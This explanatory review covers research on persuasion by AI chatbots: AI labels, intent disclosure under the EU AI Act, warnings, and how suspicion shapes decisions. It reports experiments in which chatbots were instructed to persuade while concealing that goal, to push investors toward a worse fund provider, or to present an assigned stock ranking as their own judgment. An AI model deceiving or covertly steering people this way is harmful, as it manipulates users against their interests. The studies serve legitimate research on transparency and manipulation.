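In experiments by Tomaino and a co-author, participants argued back less and were persuaded more when they believed they were talking with an AI rather than another person. The researchers' explanation is that some people see no point in resisting an AI. The conversations concerned matters of taste, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. In both groups, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view.

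In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that AI cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. When a friend disagrees with us, we usually try to change their mind, which makes us rehearse our own case. People who expect the other side never to change position may not try, leaving their own view undefended.

The explanation suggests that the effect should be strongest when the AI seems to have a fixed position and the subject matters little, though the studies did not test this. But directors who know that a supplier's agent has authority to lower the price have a reason to argue with it, because it could save them money. Arguing less might also end a conversation sooner, but Tomaino does not report any measure of time.

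*Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) found that consumers were more likely to accept a worse-than-expected offer from an AI than from a human, but responded more favourably to a human when the offer was better than expected. This is because people see weaker intentions behind an AI's offer, so they don't blame it for greed or thank it for kindness.

In their summary, Garvey and colleagues give the example of a passenger who rides into town and is then quoted three times the price for the return trip. The passenger is more likely to pay if software sets the price than if a person does. The researchers call this a "blind spot" because the trip costs the same either way. When an AI is made more humanlike, people see stronger intentions in it, so they give it more credit for good offers and more blame for bad ones.

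This finding is in tension with the money games, in which people demanded very slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human before accepting a split. One difference is that ChatGPT was deciding for a real person who would keep the money, so there was still a selfish motive. The same is true of a supplier's negotiating agent. Directors who receive a high price from it are likely to recognize that the price serves the supplier, so the blind spot may be smaller for them than for a passenger who thinks a formula set the price.

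### Why the results conflict

Labelling a chatbot as an AI can change behaviour only if people don't already know it is one, and in live chat they often do. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, whether or not they had seen a label. Of those who had seen none, 29.5% falsely remembered one. Unsurprisingly, the label did not change how much the chatbot persuaded people, whereas a notice that also revealed its persuasive intent and instructions cut persuasion roughly in half. The telephone customers of 2019, in contrast, presumably thought an undisclosed AI caller was a person, so disclosure gave them new information.

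In the policy experiment, the AI label changed who readers thought had written the text but did not change their opinions of the policy. Almost 95% of readers who saw the label thought that an AI had written the text, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. Prior knowledge that the author was an AI therefore cannot explain the results for written messages.

The findings may also conflict because people in real life can walk away, whereas paid participants stay to the end. This must matter for unsolicited messages, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their experiment could not measure it because participants had to chat for at least two rounds. But it explains less of the conflict than one might expect. Luo and colleagues found that hang-ups did not explain the drop in sales, and the Chinese borrowers were no more likely to hang up on an AI within the first ten seconds.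 Players in the money games could not refuse to deal with ChatGPT, yet they trusted it less. In the study of conspiracy beliefs, more people dropped out when they expected an expert (47.5%) than when they expected an AI (42.7%).

Money is a more promising explanation, because the sales calls and the games involved real gains and losses while the policy messages required nothing of people. But money can't fully explain the difference either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a product with a chatbot's help and could later take cash instead. More than half picked a sponsored product, compared with about 20% expected by chance, even though they knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain products. The COVID-19 debates involved no money, yet people still responded better to a speaker they believed was human. What people have at stake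 may therefore matter more than whether it is financial.

Most of the evidence suggests that knowing the speaker is an AI matters more when people can't judge the message without relying on the speaker. A reader can weigh the reasons in an argument about college athletes without knowing who wrote it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can only weigh what the partner is likely to do. The players in Dvorak and colleagues' games expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from humans, and this belief accounted for part of the loss.

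Research on pictures also finds that AI labels reduce persuasion. A photograph persuades partly because viewers assume that a camera recorded a real event, and an AI label removes that assumption. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. People also became less willing to share the posts. For text, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

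Two results do not fit easily. The COVID-19 chatbot relied on arguments, yet its label still mattered. The telephone customers could presumably have judged the terms of the offer for themselves. Choi and colleagues describe that offer as an attractive loan renewal. If it was better than customers expected, Garvey and colleagues' theory predicts that an AI would get too little credit for making it. But the theory also implies that AI callers should do well with unwelcome requests, and they did badly at collecting debts. A demand for repayment differs from a price, though, because many people feel a moral duty to repay, and they may be less ashamed to let down a machine than a person.

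A supplier's agent, like a manager who admits to using ChatGPT, therefore has more trouble persuading the board with assurances than with figures the board can check. If the agent promises to put the board's orders first when stocks run low, the supplier could write that promise into the contract with a penalty for breaking it. The board would then have less reason to care who made the promise, though its lawyers would need time to review the extra clause.

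The speed of real negotiations is little help in choosing between these explanations. Wang and colleagues mention that AI agents from Pactum negotiate with vendors for Walmart and close deals in days instead of weeks or months. Much of the time saved may be on Walmart's side, where software does work that would otherwise wait for busy staff. The figure does not show whether vendors decide any faster, or what they would do if the buyer were less important to them.

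### What European law requires chatbots to reveal

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The act's text, as adopted in 2024, requires the notice to be clear and to come no later than the first interaction, with an exception where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the article does not prescribe a particular interface, so providers can choose how to word and display the notice.

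This duty requires disclosing that the speaker is an AI, but not what it intends. The evidence so far suggests that such a notice will hardly weaken the arguments of a text chatbot that almost everyone already recognises as an AI. It should matter more for telephone agents that can pass for human. They can no longer wait until late in the call to identify themselves, and late disclosure was one of the conditions that reduced the loss of sales in 2019.

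The rule could also reduce cooperation when people would otherwise have given an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt. Dvorak and colleagues make this point about their own games, in which payoffs fell only when the use of AI was transparent. They recommend giving people better grounds for trust, such as rigorous independent testing of the systems, and do not argue for secrecy.

This duty doesn't apply to a sales manager who drafts a letter with ChatGPT and signs it herself, because the board is dealing with her and not directly with an AI system. If she has an AI agent negotiate with the directors directly, they must be told in its first message that it is an AI, unless that is already obvious.

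## What happens when people know the AI is trying to persuade them?

European law now requires the supplier's agent to tell the directors that it is an AI. The law does not require intent disclosure, which would mean also telling them that the agent has been instructed to get their signature by Friday. Psychologists were studying such warnings by the early 1960s, and their theories suggest that a speaker's motive should matter more to listeners than its identity. In 2026, two research teams tested this on chatbots, and both found that a short notice about motives roughly halved the chatbot's effect on opinions. In other experiments, people noticed what the AI was doing and followed it anyway.

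### How recognising a tactic changes a message

Most of this research builds on *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). Friestad and Wright objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions* (Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis) lists the model's three kinds of knowledge that people bring to a persuasion attempt. Topic knowledge is about the subject itself, such as what machine parts cost and how often deliveries arrive late. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, such as a supplier's record and what it stands to gain. Persuasion knowledge is about persuasion in general, such as knowing that sellers often set deadlines to hurry buyers, and that a buyer can ask for a discount to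 be extended by a week.

The director who noticed that the agent's letter answers objections nobody has raised might at first take this for thoroughness. Then it occurs to her that a seller might answer an objection early to keep the board from discussing it properly. She now reads the same words as a tactic, which Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. This draws her attention away from the contract and towards why the letter says this, and she may revise her opinion of the supplier as well as of the offer.

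What she does next depends on her goals. If she wants a good contract, she may decide that answering objections in advance is fair and think no worse of the supplier. She may also discount the letter, ask for evidence or refuse. Persuasion knowledge therefore helps people resist but does not ensure that they will.

People may not use their persuasion knowledge at all. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argue that customers use it once they infer that a salesperson's behaviour may have a persuasive motive. Whether they infer this depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much attention they can spare. The motive is easier to see when a shop assistant praises a customer's taste while she is still deciding than when he does so after she has paid. A customer who is working out loan repayments in her head may not wonder why he said it. Nielsen,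 Bellger and Siems, who apply the model to customers' doubts about companies' good works, summarise that people use persuasion knowledge less when the motive is hidden and the situation is demanding.

A conversation with a chatbot can easily meet both conditions. It may sound like neutral help, and it may present dozens of facts in 15 minutes, which leaves people little attention to consider who benefits. Intent disclosure states the motive in advance, so people no longer have to infer it while following the argument.

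### Reactance, forewarning and inoculation

Researchers use three related terms for resistance to persuasion. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that somebody seems to be threatening. Someone who hears that a letter is meant to change her mind may reject it simply because she dislikes being steered, even if she knows nothing about its subject. Forewarning is information that a persuasion attempt is coming, which may or may not provoke reactance. Inoculation is practice in resisting an argument. The psychologist William McGuire gave people weak versions of an argument against their beliefs so that they could better resist a strong version later.

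Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, ran two meta-analyses of forewarning experiments. One covered experiments that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, and the other covered experiments that measured them after the message. Wood and Quinn left out inoculation experiments because inoculation gives people arguments about the issue as well as a warning.

After hearing the message, warned people resisted it more than unwarned people did. They also resisted in advance when the topic was important to them and had immediate consequences, apparently by rehearsing arguments for their own view. When the topic mattered less to them, they moved towards the persuader's position before hearing the message. Wood and Quinn suggest that this is because people don't like to feel gullible. People who expect to lose an argument can avoid embarrassment by agreeing beforehand,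 because then the persuader hasn't changed their mind.

Wood and Quinn expected this early agreement to be most likely when the warning describes a message that will be hard to resist, because it is very persuasive or comes from an expert. Announcing that an AI with a reputation for superhuman persuasion will make the case could therefore move some listeners toward its position before it starts. However, the shift tends to be brief. In earlier experiments that Wood and Quinn review, people returned to their original position when the researchers cancelled the message, and early agreement had little influence on how persuasive the message eventually was. A board choosing a supplier for three years also has a great deal at stake, so its directors are more likely to prepare objections than to give in early.

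Warnings had a modest effect in these older experiments. An earlier meta-analysis by William Benoit, which Wood and Quinn describe, covered 12 studies and found an average correlation of 0.18 between receiving a warning and being less persuaded. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to about 0.37 standard deviations. Benoit also found that a delay between the warning and the message made no difference. This counts against the theory that warnings work by letting people prepare counterarguments, because extra time should then have increased their resistance. It fits reactance better, since people can resent being steered without preparing anything.

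### A card that reveals the chatbot's instructions

In the last week of July 2026, just before the European disclosure duty took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each discuss a policy proposal with a chatbot. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade through facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. They took the 60 proposals from an earlier study, choosing ones on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive, because a warning can only reduce persuasion where some occurs.

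Participants rated their support on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A third saw no notice. Another third first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which identified their partner as a chatbot. The rest saw the same card with the position the chatbot would defend, the opening part of its instructions word for word, and a disclosure that it had been ordered not to admit what it was doing. The card stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated its main point throughout the chat. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not change its approach in response.

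| Notice | Average shift in opinion (points) | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | Feeling deceived (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.1% | 1.78 |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% | 1.74 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% | 2.02 |

The intent notice reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, after adjustment for initial opinions (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The researchers counted open disagreement by searching participants' messages for phrases such as "not convinced" and "I doubt". In the questionnaire, people who had seen the intent notice also reported more counterarguing, such as looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments (0.49 points higher on a seven-point scale). They rated the chatbot more manipulative (by 0.62 points), felt about 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale, and stayed in the chat slightly longer.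 But they were no angrier, and anger was very low in all three groups. Classic reactance involves some irritation as well as opposing thoughts, so critical thinking seems a better description of their response.

The intent notice also damaged the campaign's reputation. Participants who saw it rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and agreed 0.35 points more with statements such as the claim that an organisation using this approach is untrustworthy. The AI label alone had no such effect. Even with the notice, judgments were fairly mild. According to the researchers' statistical models, someone with a neutral view of the policy who had seen the notice would rate the campaign's acceptability at about 4.5, above the midpoint of 4, and would tend to disagree that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, with a score of about 3.2.

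Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the intent notice as a whole, so nobody knows which part of it caused the effect. The line about concealment may have mattered a good deal, because an order to hide a purpose gives people a reason for distrust beyond the purpose itself. A supplier whose agent openly says it wants to sell would have no such order to reveal and might lose less trust. The researchers also cite earlier work on Facebook advertising in which disclosing intent made little difference when the intent was already obvious. A board already knows that a supplier's agent wants a sale, so the notice would probably matter more for an assistant that seems to be on the board's side, such as a research tool that quietly favours one supplier because that supplier pays for it.

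### A warning about chatbots in general

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a vaguer warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. The warning said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. It did not say that the chatbot in the experiment would do any of this.

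In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

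When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced opinion change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, a less impressive effect than the percentage suggests. Many of the conversations evidently moved people little even without a warning. In the second experiment, the general warning's effect narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers analysed it separately.

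That experiment also included a more specific warning, which added that the AI had been instructed to persuade participants and in which direction. It worked no better than the general one. In the British experiment, an AI label had no effect until the researchers added the chatbot's intent. Campbell and Kirmani's account would explain both results, since the motive only has to come to mind. The British label alone didn't mention motives, while even the general American warning raised the possibility of a hidden one. But the American comparison was imprecise, with confidence intervals almost 7 points wide for each warning, so a moderate advantage for the specific one could have gone undetected.

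If a general warning is enough, the supplier's cooperation matters less, because a company secretary can put the warning at the front of the board papers without asking any supplier. Companies that deploy persuasive AI have little reason to publish its instructions and may describe them misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit. But a general warning may become less effective with repetition. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that people would get used to their notice, and neither team tested the effect of many warnings.

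### What the persuader keeps

Participants in the British experiment who were told of the chatbot's intent and instructions still moved 6.3 points towards its position. Given the margin of error in the difference between the groups, between 3.4 and 8.2 points of the original 12.6-point shift remained. Forgetting explains part of this remaining shift, because only 79% of those who had seen the intent notice correctly recalled it at the end. For people who remembered it, the researchers estimate that the shift fell by 8.6 points, which would leave about 4.5.

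A chatbot that has just shown people its instructions seems to persuade about as well as the laypeople in the Oxford experiments, whose listeners had no such warning. The comparison favours the chatbot, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked proposals on which AI persuasion had worked well. They also had no control group that discussed a neutral topic, so some of the 6.3-point shift may have happened without persuasion. If 2 points did, the notice would have cut real persuasion by about 60%, from 10.6 points to 4.3.

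Whether six points matter depends on how close someone is to changing sides. Suppose a director votes for any contract she rates above 50, and the chatbot moves everyone's rating by the average amount. Without the notice, the chatbot would win over anyone who started above 37.4. With the notice, it would win over only those who started above 43.7. The notice therefore changes the votes only of directors who started between those two figures. A director who started at 46 would still be won over, and one who started at 30 would vote against the contract even without the notice.

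For a political campaign, halving the effect could remove most of the financial advantage of using AI. Simon cites an estimate of what the AI costs per persuaded voter. If a notice halved the share of voters who changed their minds and left other costs unchanged, that figure would double to between $96 and $150, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The campaign would also have a worse reputation among the people it contacted.

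The six-point shift shows moderate resistance, which is impressive for a card that takes ten seconds to read, particularly since the AI label alone had no effect. The card's effect was 0.25 standard deviations, somewhat below the 0.37 implied by Benoit's review of much older experiments, so neither the novelty of AI nor its reputation for persuasiveness seems to have made people unusually resistant once they knew its purpose. Participants only rated policies, so we can infer little from these results about whether a warned board would sign.

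### When people notice and go along anyway

In an experiment on investment advice, people recognised that an AI was adapting its case to them, but this did not protect them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, which it defended as its own judgment. It used the same evidence about the companies with everyone, but for half of the participants it tied its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values.

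Those participants noticed the tailoring, rating the advice 5.57 out of seven for drawing on their personal situation, compared with 3.39 in the other half. They also felt more influenced (5.20 compared with 4.46). Yet 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those whose advice was not tailored this way, and they moved further towards the AI's recommendation. Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness did not detectably change.

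This does not contradict the warning experiments. Nobody told the investors that the researchers had chosen the ranking before the conversation began. The investors recognised the tailoring but had no particular reason to connect it with a motive, since people usually see an adviser's attention to their circumstances as good service. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the meaning of the message had not changed. The participants also reported feeling influenced only after they had submitted their new rankings, so their reports could be accurate even if they had not been on their guard when they changed their minds.

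People who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards it, even though they judged its recommendation less correct than other people did. This is partly because they had more room to move. Still, a low opinion of advice is a poor sign that a person has resisted it.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 participants wear virtual-reality headsets and each hold four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size and adjusted its tone. Before participants knew this, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the ordinary one on a seven-point scale. Just before the third conversation, the researchers told them that the chatbot would now read these signals.

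After the disclosure, ratings of persuasiveness fell, and the adaptive chatbot's lead shrank to 0.33 points. But participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot about as much as before, so they apparently thought less of the persuader without becoming harder to persuade. The evidence is thin, because 24 people are too few to rule out a sizeable drop in persuasion. The disclosure also always came halfway through, when participants may have been tired of arguing. And it revealed only the chatbot's technique. Participants already knew that the chatbot was arguing the other side, because it contradicted every opinion they gave.

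### Profit motives

The motive a business most needs to disclose is usually profit. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a preprint from a company that studies how AI assistants present brands, reports that Farmer and Harding (2026) found that explicit signals of a profit motive can lower what people are willing to pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to products recommended by a human. The preprint does not give the size of the reduction, and willingness to pay does not show whether people would actually buy.

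The result fits the earlier finding that people see weaker intentions behind an AI's offer than behind a person's. A customer who assumes that software has no motive to sell has no reason to discount its recommendations. A profit signal corrects that assumption. Customers learn little from the same signal about a human salesperson, because most already expect a salesperson to want the sale. This explanation is an inference and would need its own test.

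An experiment with actual choices gave a different result. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants decide how much to invest in an index fund in each period and then choose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value. If *x* is the sum invested each time, *β* the purchase fee and *α* the share taken at the end, the payout is proportional to

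(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*)

so one provider leaves the investor with more money however the market performs. Suppose provider A charges 1 per purchase and takes 3% at the end, while provider B charges 4 and takes 1%. Someone who invests 100 each time does better with A (96.0 compared with 95.0), but someone who invests 200 does better with B (194.0 compared with 193.0). Few people will see this at a glance.

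Some participants could consult a chatbot instructed to promote either the better or the worse provider. When it promoted the better one, the share of investors who chose correctly rose by 23.6 percentage points compared with receiving no advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share fell by 29.3 points. Other participants were told that the chatbot came from their bank, which had a financial interest in their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider. This disclosure made no significant difference in either direction. Greubel and colleagues also note that in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, explicitly labeling sponsored products did not make the chatbots significantly less persuasive.

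One explanation is that the investors needed help. Someone who rates a housing policy already has an opinion to fall back on, but an investor who can't compare the two sets of fees must either follow the chatbot's recommendation or guess. Following a biased adviser can seem better than guessing, particularly when the adviser's reasoning sounds careful. A disclosure may also be too vague to act on, since learning that a bank has an interest is less specific than reading an instruction to promote a particular provider. The other half of Campbell and Kirmani's account may apply too, because people who are comparing fees have less attention left for the bank's motives.

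The policy experiments suggest that a notice about motives weakens arguments considerably, but in the fund experiment, disclosing the motive did not measurably help. That result matters for compliance because the investors chose a product, which is closer to a purchase than rating an argument.

### Better judgment or less listening?

A warning improves discernment if it reduces the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice. If it reduces both equally, people are just listening less. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly lower general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). They take this as a sign that the effect was at least partly specific to political persuasion. The result rules out a broad collapse of trust, but it doesn't show that people became better at telling sound arguments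 from misleading ones, because someone can trust AI as much as before and still discount everything a particular chatbot says.

The evidence so far looks more like a general discount. Automated fact-checking in the British experiment rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, so the intent notice mostly weakened arguments built from true statements. Some discount was still sensible because a one-sided selection of true statements can mislead, but the notice gave participants no way to find out what the chatbot had left out. The notice appeared to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies, although the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which exaggerates how uniform the effect was. The effect of the American warnings likewise did not vary significantly between topics or between factual and emotional appeals.

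The Oxford experiments support the same conclusion, since people's suspicion was a very poor guide to which claims were false. If people can't tell which claims deserve suspicion, making them more suspicious will not help them identify the false ones.

A general discount can still be worth having, depending on how often the AI is right. The fund experiment provides figures for an illustration. If the chatbot promotes the better provider in a share *q* of conversations, it changes the proportion of correct choices by

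23.6*q* − 29.3(1 − *q*)

percentage points. This is zero when *q* is about 0.55. Suppose a warning halved the chatbot's influence in both directions, which the bank's disclosure did not do. If the chatbot promoted the better provider 90% of the time, its benefit would fall from about 18 points to 9, and the warning would leave investors worse off. If it did so only 20% of the time, its harm would fall from about 19 points to 9, and the warning would help. A regulator who wants to put the same notice on every persuasive chatbot therefore needs some idea of how many of them give good advice.

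Disclosure could also be a problem for public health agencies and election officials, who may want to use persuasive chatbots too. An honest agency that discloses its purpose could lose as much influence as a dishonest advertiser, along with some goodwill. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this drawback but still favour disclosing intent. They suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires political advertisements to carry a label, the sponsor's name and, if personal data was used to target them, an explanation of how the audience was selected. Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested whether their warning also weakens persuasion that benefits people, and they caution that the warning might work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

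Warnings do little for discernment, probably because they add only one of the three kinds of knowledge in Friestad and Wright's model. People learn about the persuader's motives and methods, but nothing more about housing, fund fees or machine parts. A director who learns that the supplier's agent has instructions to get a signature by Friday has reason to doubt the whole letter. She needs topic knowledge, such as a competitor's price or the supplier's delivery record over the past three years, to find out which parts deserve that doubt.

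## Does suspicion make people decide more slowly, or just refuse?

A director who doubts a supplier's letter can check the supplier's delivery record before she votes, vote no at once, or leave the letter unread. All three count as resistance, and an experiment that measures only opinions or sales cannot distinguish them. Checking makes the decision slower, refusing at once makes it faster, and ignoring the letter gives researchers no response time to measure.

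Averages can hide which reaction occurred. Suppose ten boards that would normally answer a letter in five days all become suspicious of it. Four check the offer for 15 days, four refuse in one day and two never reply. The eight that answer take eight days on average, so suspicion seems to slow decisions down. If only two boards check and six refuse, the average is 4.5 days, and suspicion seems to speed decisions up. A researcher studying defensive slowing would have to count how many boards reacted in each way and separately time those that checked the offer.

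### Doubt and settled distrust

Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, draw on earlier work to distinguish suspicion from distrust. Suspicious people are unsure whether someone's motives are honest, so they are willing to look for information about them. Distrustful people already expect bad motives and are less willing to look. On this account, a director who wonders whether the agent is hiding late deliveries will ask for the records, while one who is certain of it will vote no on Monday.

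The distinction is about how much people search, so the link to time is an inference. Settled distrust does not always end in refusal either. *The value of distrust* (Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, 2008) notes that people tend to avoid someone they distrust, but also to be on guard when they do deal with that person. A board that distrusts a supplier can avoid it if there are three other bidders, but if nobody else makes the part it needs, the board has to deal with the supplier and will probably decide slowly.

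### What suspicious people do with a message

Schul, Burnstein and Bardi (1996), in *Dealing with deceptions that are difficult to detect*, studied people who expected information from several sources and suspected that some of it was false, but could not reliably tell which, much like a board comparing bids. In four experiments, suspicious people elaborated on the messages more than unsuspicious people. The researchers propose that suspicious people prepare for false information by considering several interpretations, while unsuspicious people fit everything into one. If a supplier writes that it has invested heavily in logistics, an unsuspicious director concludes that deliveries are good, while a suspicious director also considers that they may have been bad enough to need the investment.

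Some of this happens without any decision to be careful. Distrust seems to make people think of the opposite of what they read. In *Encoding under Trust and Distrust* (2004), Schul, Mayo and Burnstein showed people a word with a cue that signalled trust or distrust, then measured how quickly they recognised another word. Reading "temporary" normally helps people recognise its synonym "transitory", but after a distrust cue they recognised "transitory" faster if they had just read "permanent". Similarly, "dark" brought "light" to mind under distrust and "night" under trust. The cue was unrelated to the words, and the effect appeared even when people could not prepare a strategy.

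Thinking of the opposite is only useful if people go on to test it. Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz, in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, used a puzzle in which participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to find the rule behind them. Most people guess that each number is two more than the last, and they usually test this guess by writing down series that fit it, such as 8, 10, 12. They learn that these series follow the rule, but not that any increasing series would. A series that breaks their guess, such as 8, 10, 18, would have shown them that the guess was too narrow.

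In one experiment, 40 students first looked at a photograph of a man, supposedly for a memory test. Among those who saw an untrustworthy-looking face, 60% tried at least one series that broke their own guess, compared with 17% of those who saw a trustworthy-looking face. In the first group, 30% found the right rule, compared with 6% in the second, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

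The other experiment, with 347 Israelis, compared people by how much they generally trusted others. Of the least trusting quarter, 69% tried a series that broke their guess, compared with 49% of the most trusting quarter. This time, the distrustful participants did not find the rule significantly more often. In both experiments, distrustful participants started with the same obvious guess as everyone else but were more willing to try to disprove it.

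A director who works this way would ask the supplier for a list of its late deliveries instead of the names of satisfied customers. That is a better test, but it doesn't have to take longer. Every participant in the number puzzle had to write six series, whichever face they had seen, so distrust changed what they tested without giving them more to do. Considering several interpretations of a letter probably does take extra time, but a board could do it within a single meeting without postponing its vote.

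### The few measurements of time

The word experiments recorded response times only to find out which ideas came to mind. Under distrust, people recognised some words sooner than others, which doesn't show that distrust slowed them down in general. Participants also had no offer to accept or refuse.

Memory experiments measure this more directly. Participants witness an event, read an account of it that contains false details, and later answer questions about what they saw. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) describe earlier work by Greene and colleagues in which people who had been warned about the account read it more slowly and resisted its false details better. Greene and colleagues argued that these readers used the extra time to scrutinise the text. Fast readers are presumably less likely to notice that the text conflicts with what they remember.

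This is defensive slowing on a small scale. But the readers had seen the event, so they could check the account against their memory. A director reading a supplier's letter about its new factory has never been there, and reading slowly will not tell her whether the factory exists. She has to send somebody to look or ask another customer, which takes days. The memory experiments are therefore probably a poor guide to how long a suspicious board would take, although they do show that a warning can make people spend more time on a message.

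One experiment on AI, by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, gives a hint in the same direction. People who had seen the chatbot's intent and instructions spent longer in the conversation and wrote 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no notice. Two rounds were compulsory, so the averages for optional messages were about 1.4 and 1.0. Enjoyment does not seem to explain the extra messages, since people who had seen the intent notice rated their enjoyment at 64.2 out of 100, slightly below the other two groups, at 66.8 and 68.3.

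They may have been staying to argue, since they also voiced more disagreement. However, someone can decide in the first minute and argue for the next five. Nobody had to give the campaign a binding answer, so the experiment measured how long people talked, which may have little to do with how long they took to decide. The compulsory rounds also prevented the kind of quick refusal that probably shortened the sales calls in which a chatbot identified itself.

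### Does the extra thought help?

Extra thought might be worth a delay if it led to better decisions. *The value of distrust* suggests that whether it does depends on how ordinary the situation is. In two of its experiments, participants repeatedly predicted an outcome from two clues and learned after each attempt whether they were right. The clues sometimes worked in the usual way, as when motivation and education both make success in a job more likely, and sometimes in an unusual way, as when motivation helps and education hurts. Distrust made participants more sensitive to the unusual patterns.

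Schul, Mayo and Burnstein give the example of a shiny red car. A trusting buyer assumes that a car that looks good also runs well, while a distrustful buyer wonders what the paint is covering. Distrust helps if the seller is hiding rust, but if most shiny cars really are in good condition, it makes the buyer pass up good cars. The researchers therefore expected trusting people to do better in normal environments.

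Stel and colleagues tested more directly whether distrust helps people recognise lies, and found that it made them worse at recognising the truth. They showed 93 students eight videos, each about 90 seconds long, of people denying that they had stolen $100. Half of these people were lying. Some students had to squint while they watched and others had to open their eyes wide, because people associate narrowed eyes with distrust and wide eyes with trust. In a second experiment, 54 other students each watched one silent video, and a third of them received no instructions about their eyes.

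| Average rating of deceptiveness (1 to 7) | Liars | Truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, squinting | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| First experiment, eyes wide | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| Second experiment, squinting | 3.19 | 5.31 |
| Second experiment, eyes wide | 3.05 | 2.89 |
| Second experiment, no instructions | 3.86 | 3.63 |

In both experiments, students who squinted considered truth-tellers more deceptive than liars. Stel and colleagues partly attribute this to false beliefs about how liars behave. Many people think that liars smile more, blink more and look away, although liars and truth-tellers do not really differ in these ways. When squinting students in the second experiment explained their judgments, they mentioned an average of 1.75 such unreliable signs for a truth-teller and 0.75 for a liar. Their extra scrutiny had focused on unreliable signs, and the machine-learning experts who searched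 abstracts for robotic phrasing may have made a similar mistake.

These results are weak evidence. In the first experiment, squinting did not make students more distrustful overall. Their average rating across liars and truth-tellers was 3.71, compared with 3.75 for students with wide eyes, and they rated the liars as more honest than the wide-eyed students did. A treatment that creates distrust should not make liars seem more honest. The second experiment had only about nine students for each combination of instructions and speaker, and only four videos, so one honest person who looked shifty could have changed the result considerably.

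The proposed explanation is also uncertain. Stel and colleagues suggest that distrust makes people deliberate consciously, which makes them worse at complex judgments such as spotting lies. They acknowledge that a large replication did not reproduce an earlier finding that people detect lies better when kept from deliberating.

Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory supports a more modest conclusion. According to the theory, people believe what others tell them unless something prompts them to stop, and this is usually sensible. Most communication is honest, so the benefits of believing people outweigh the harm from an occasional deception. People who give up this default will believe fewer lies but also fewer truths. That fits most of the earlier research that Stel and colleagues review, in which suspicion tended to make people better at detecting lies and worse at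 recognizing truths. The theory gives no reason to expect the reversal in the squinting experiments, where liars seemed more honest than truth-tellers.

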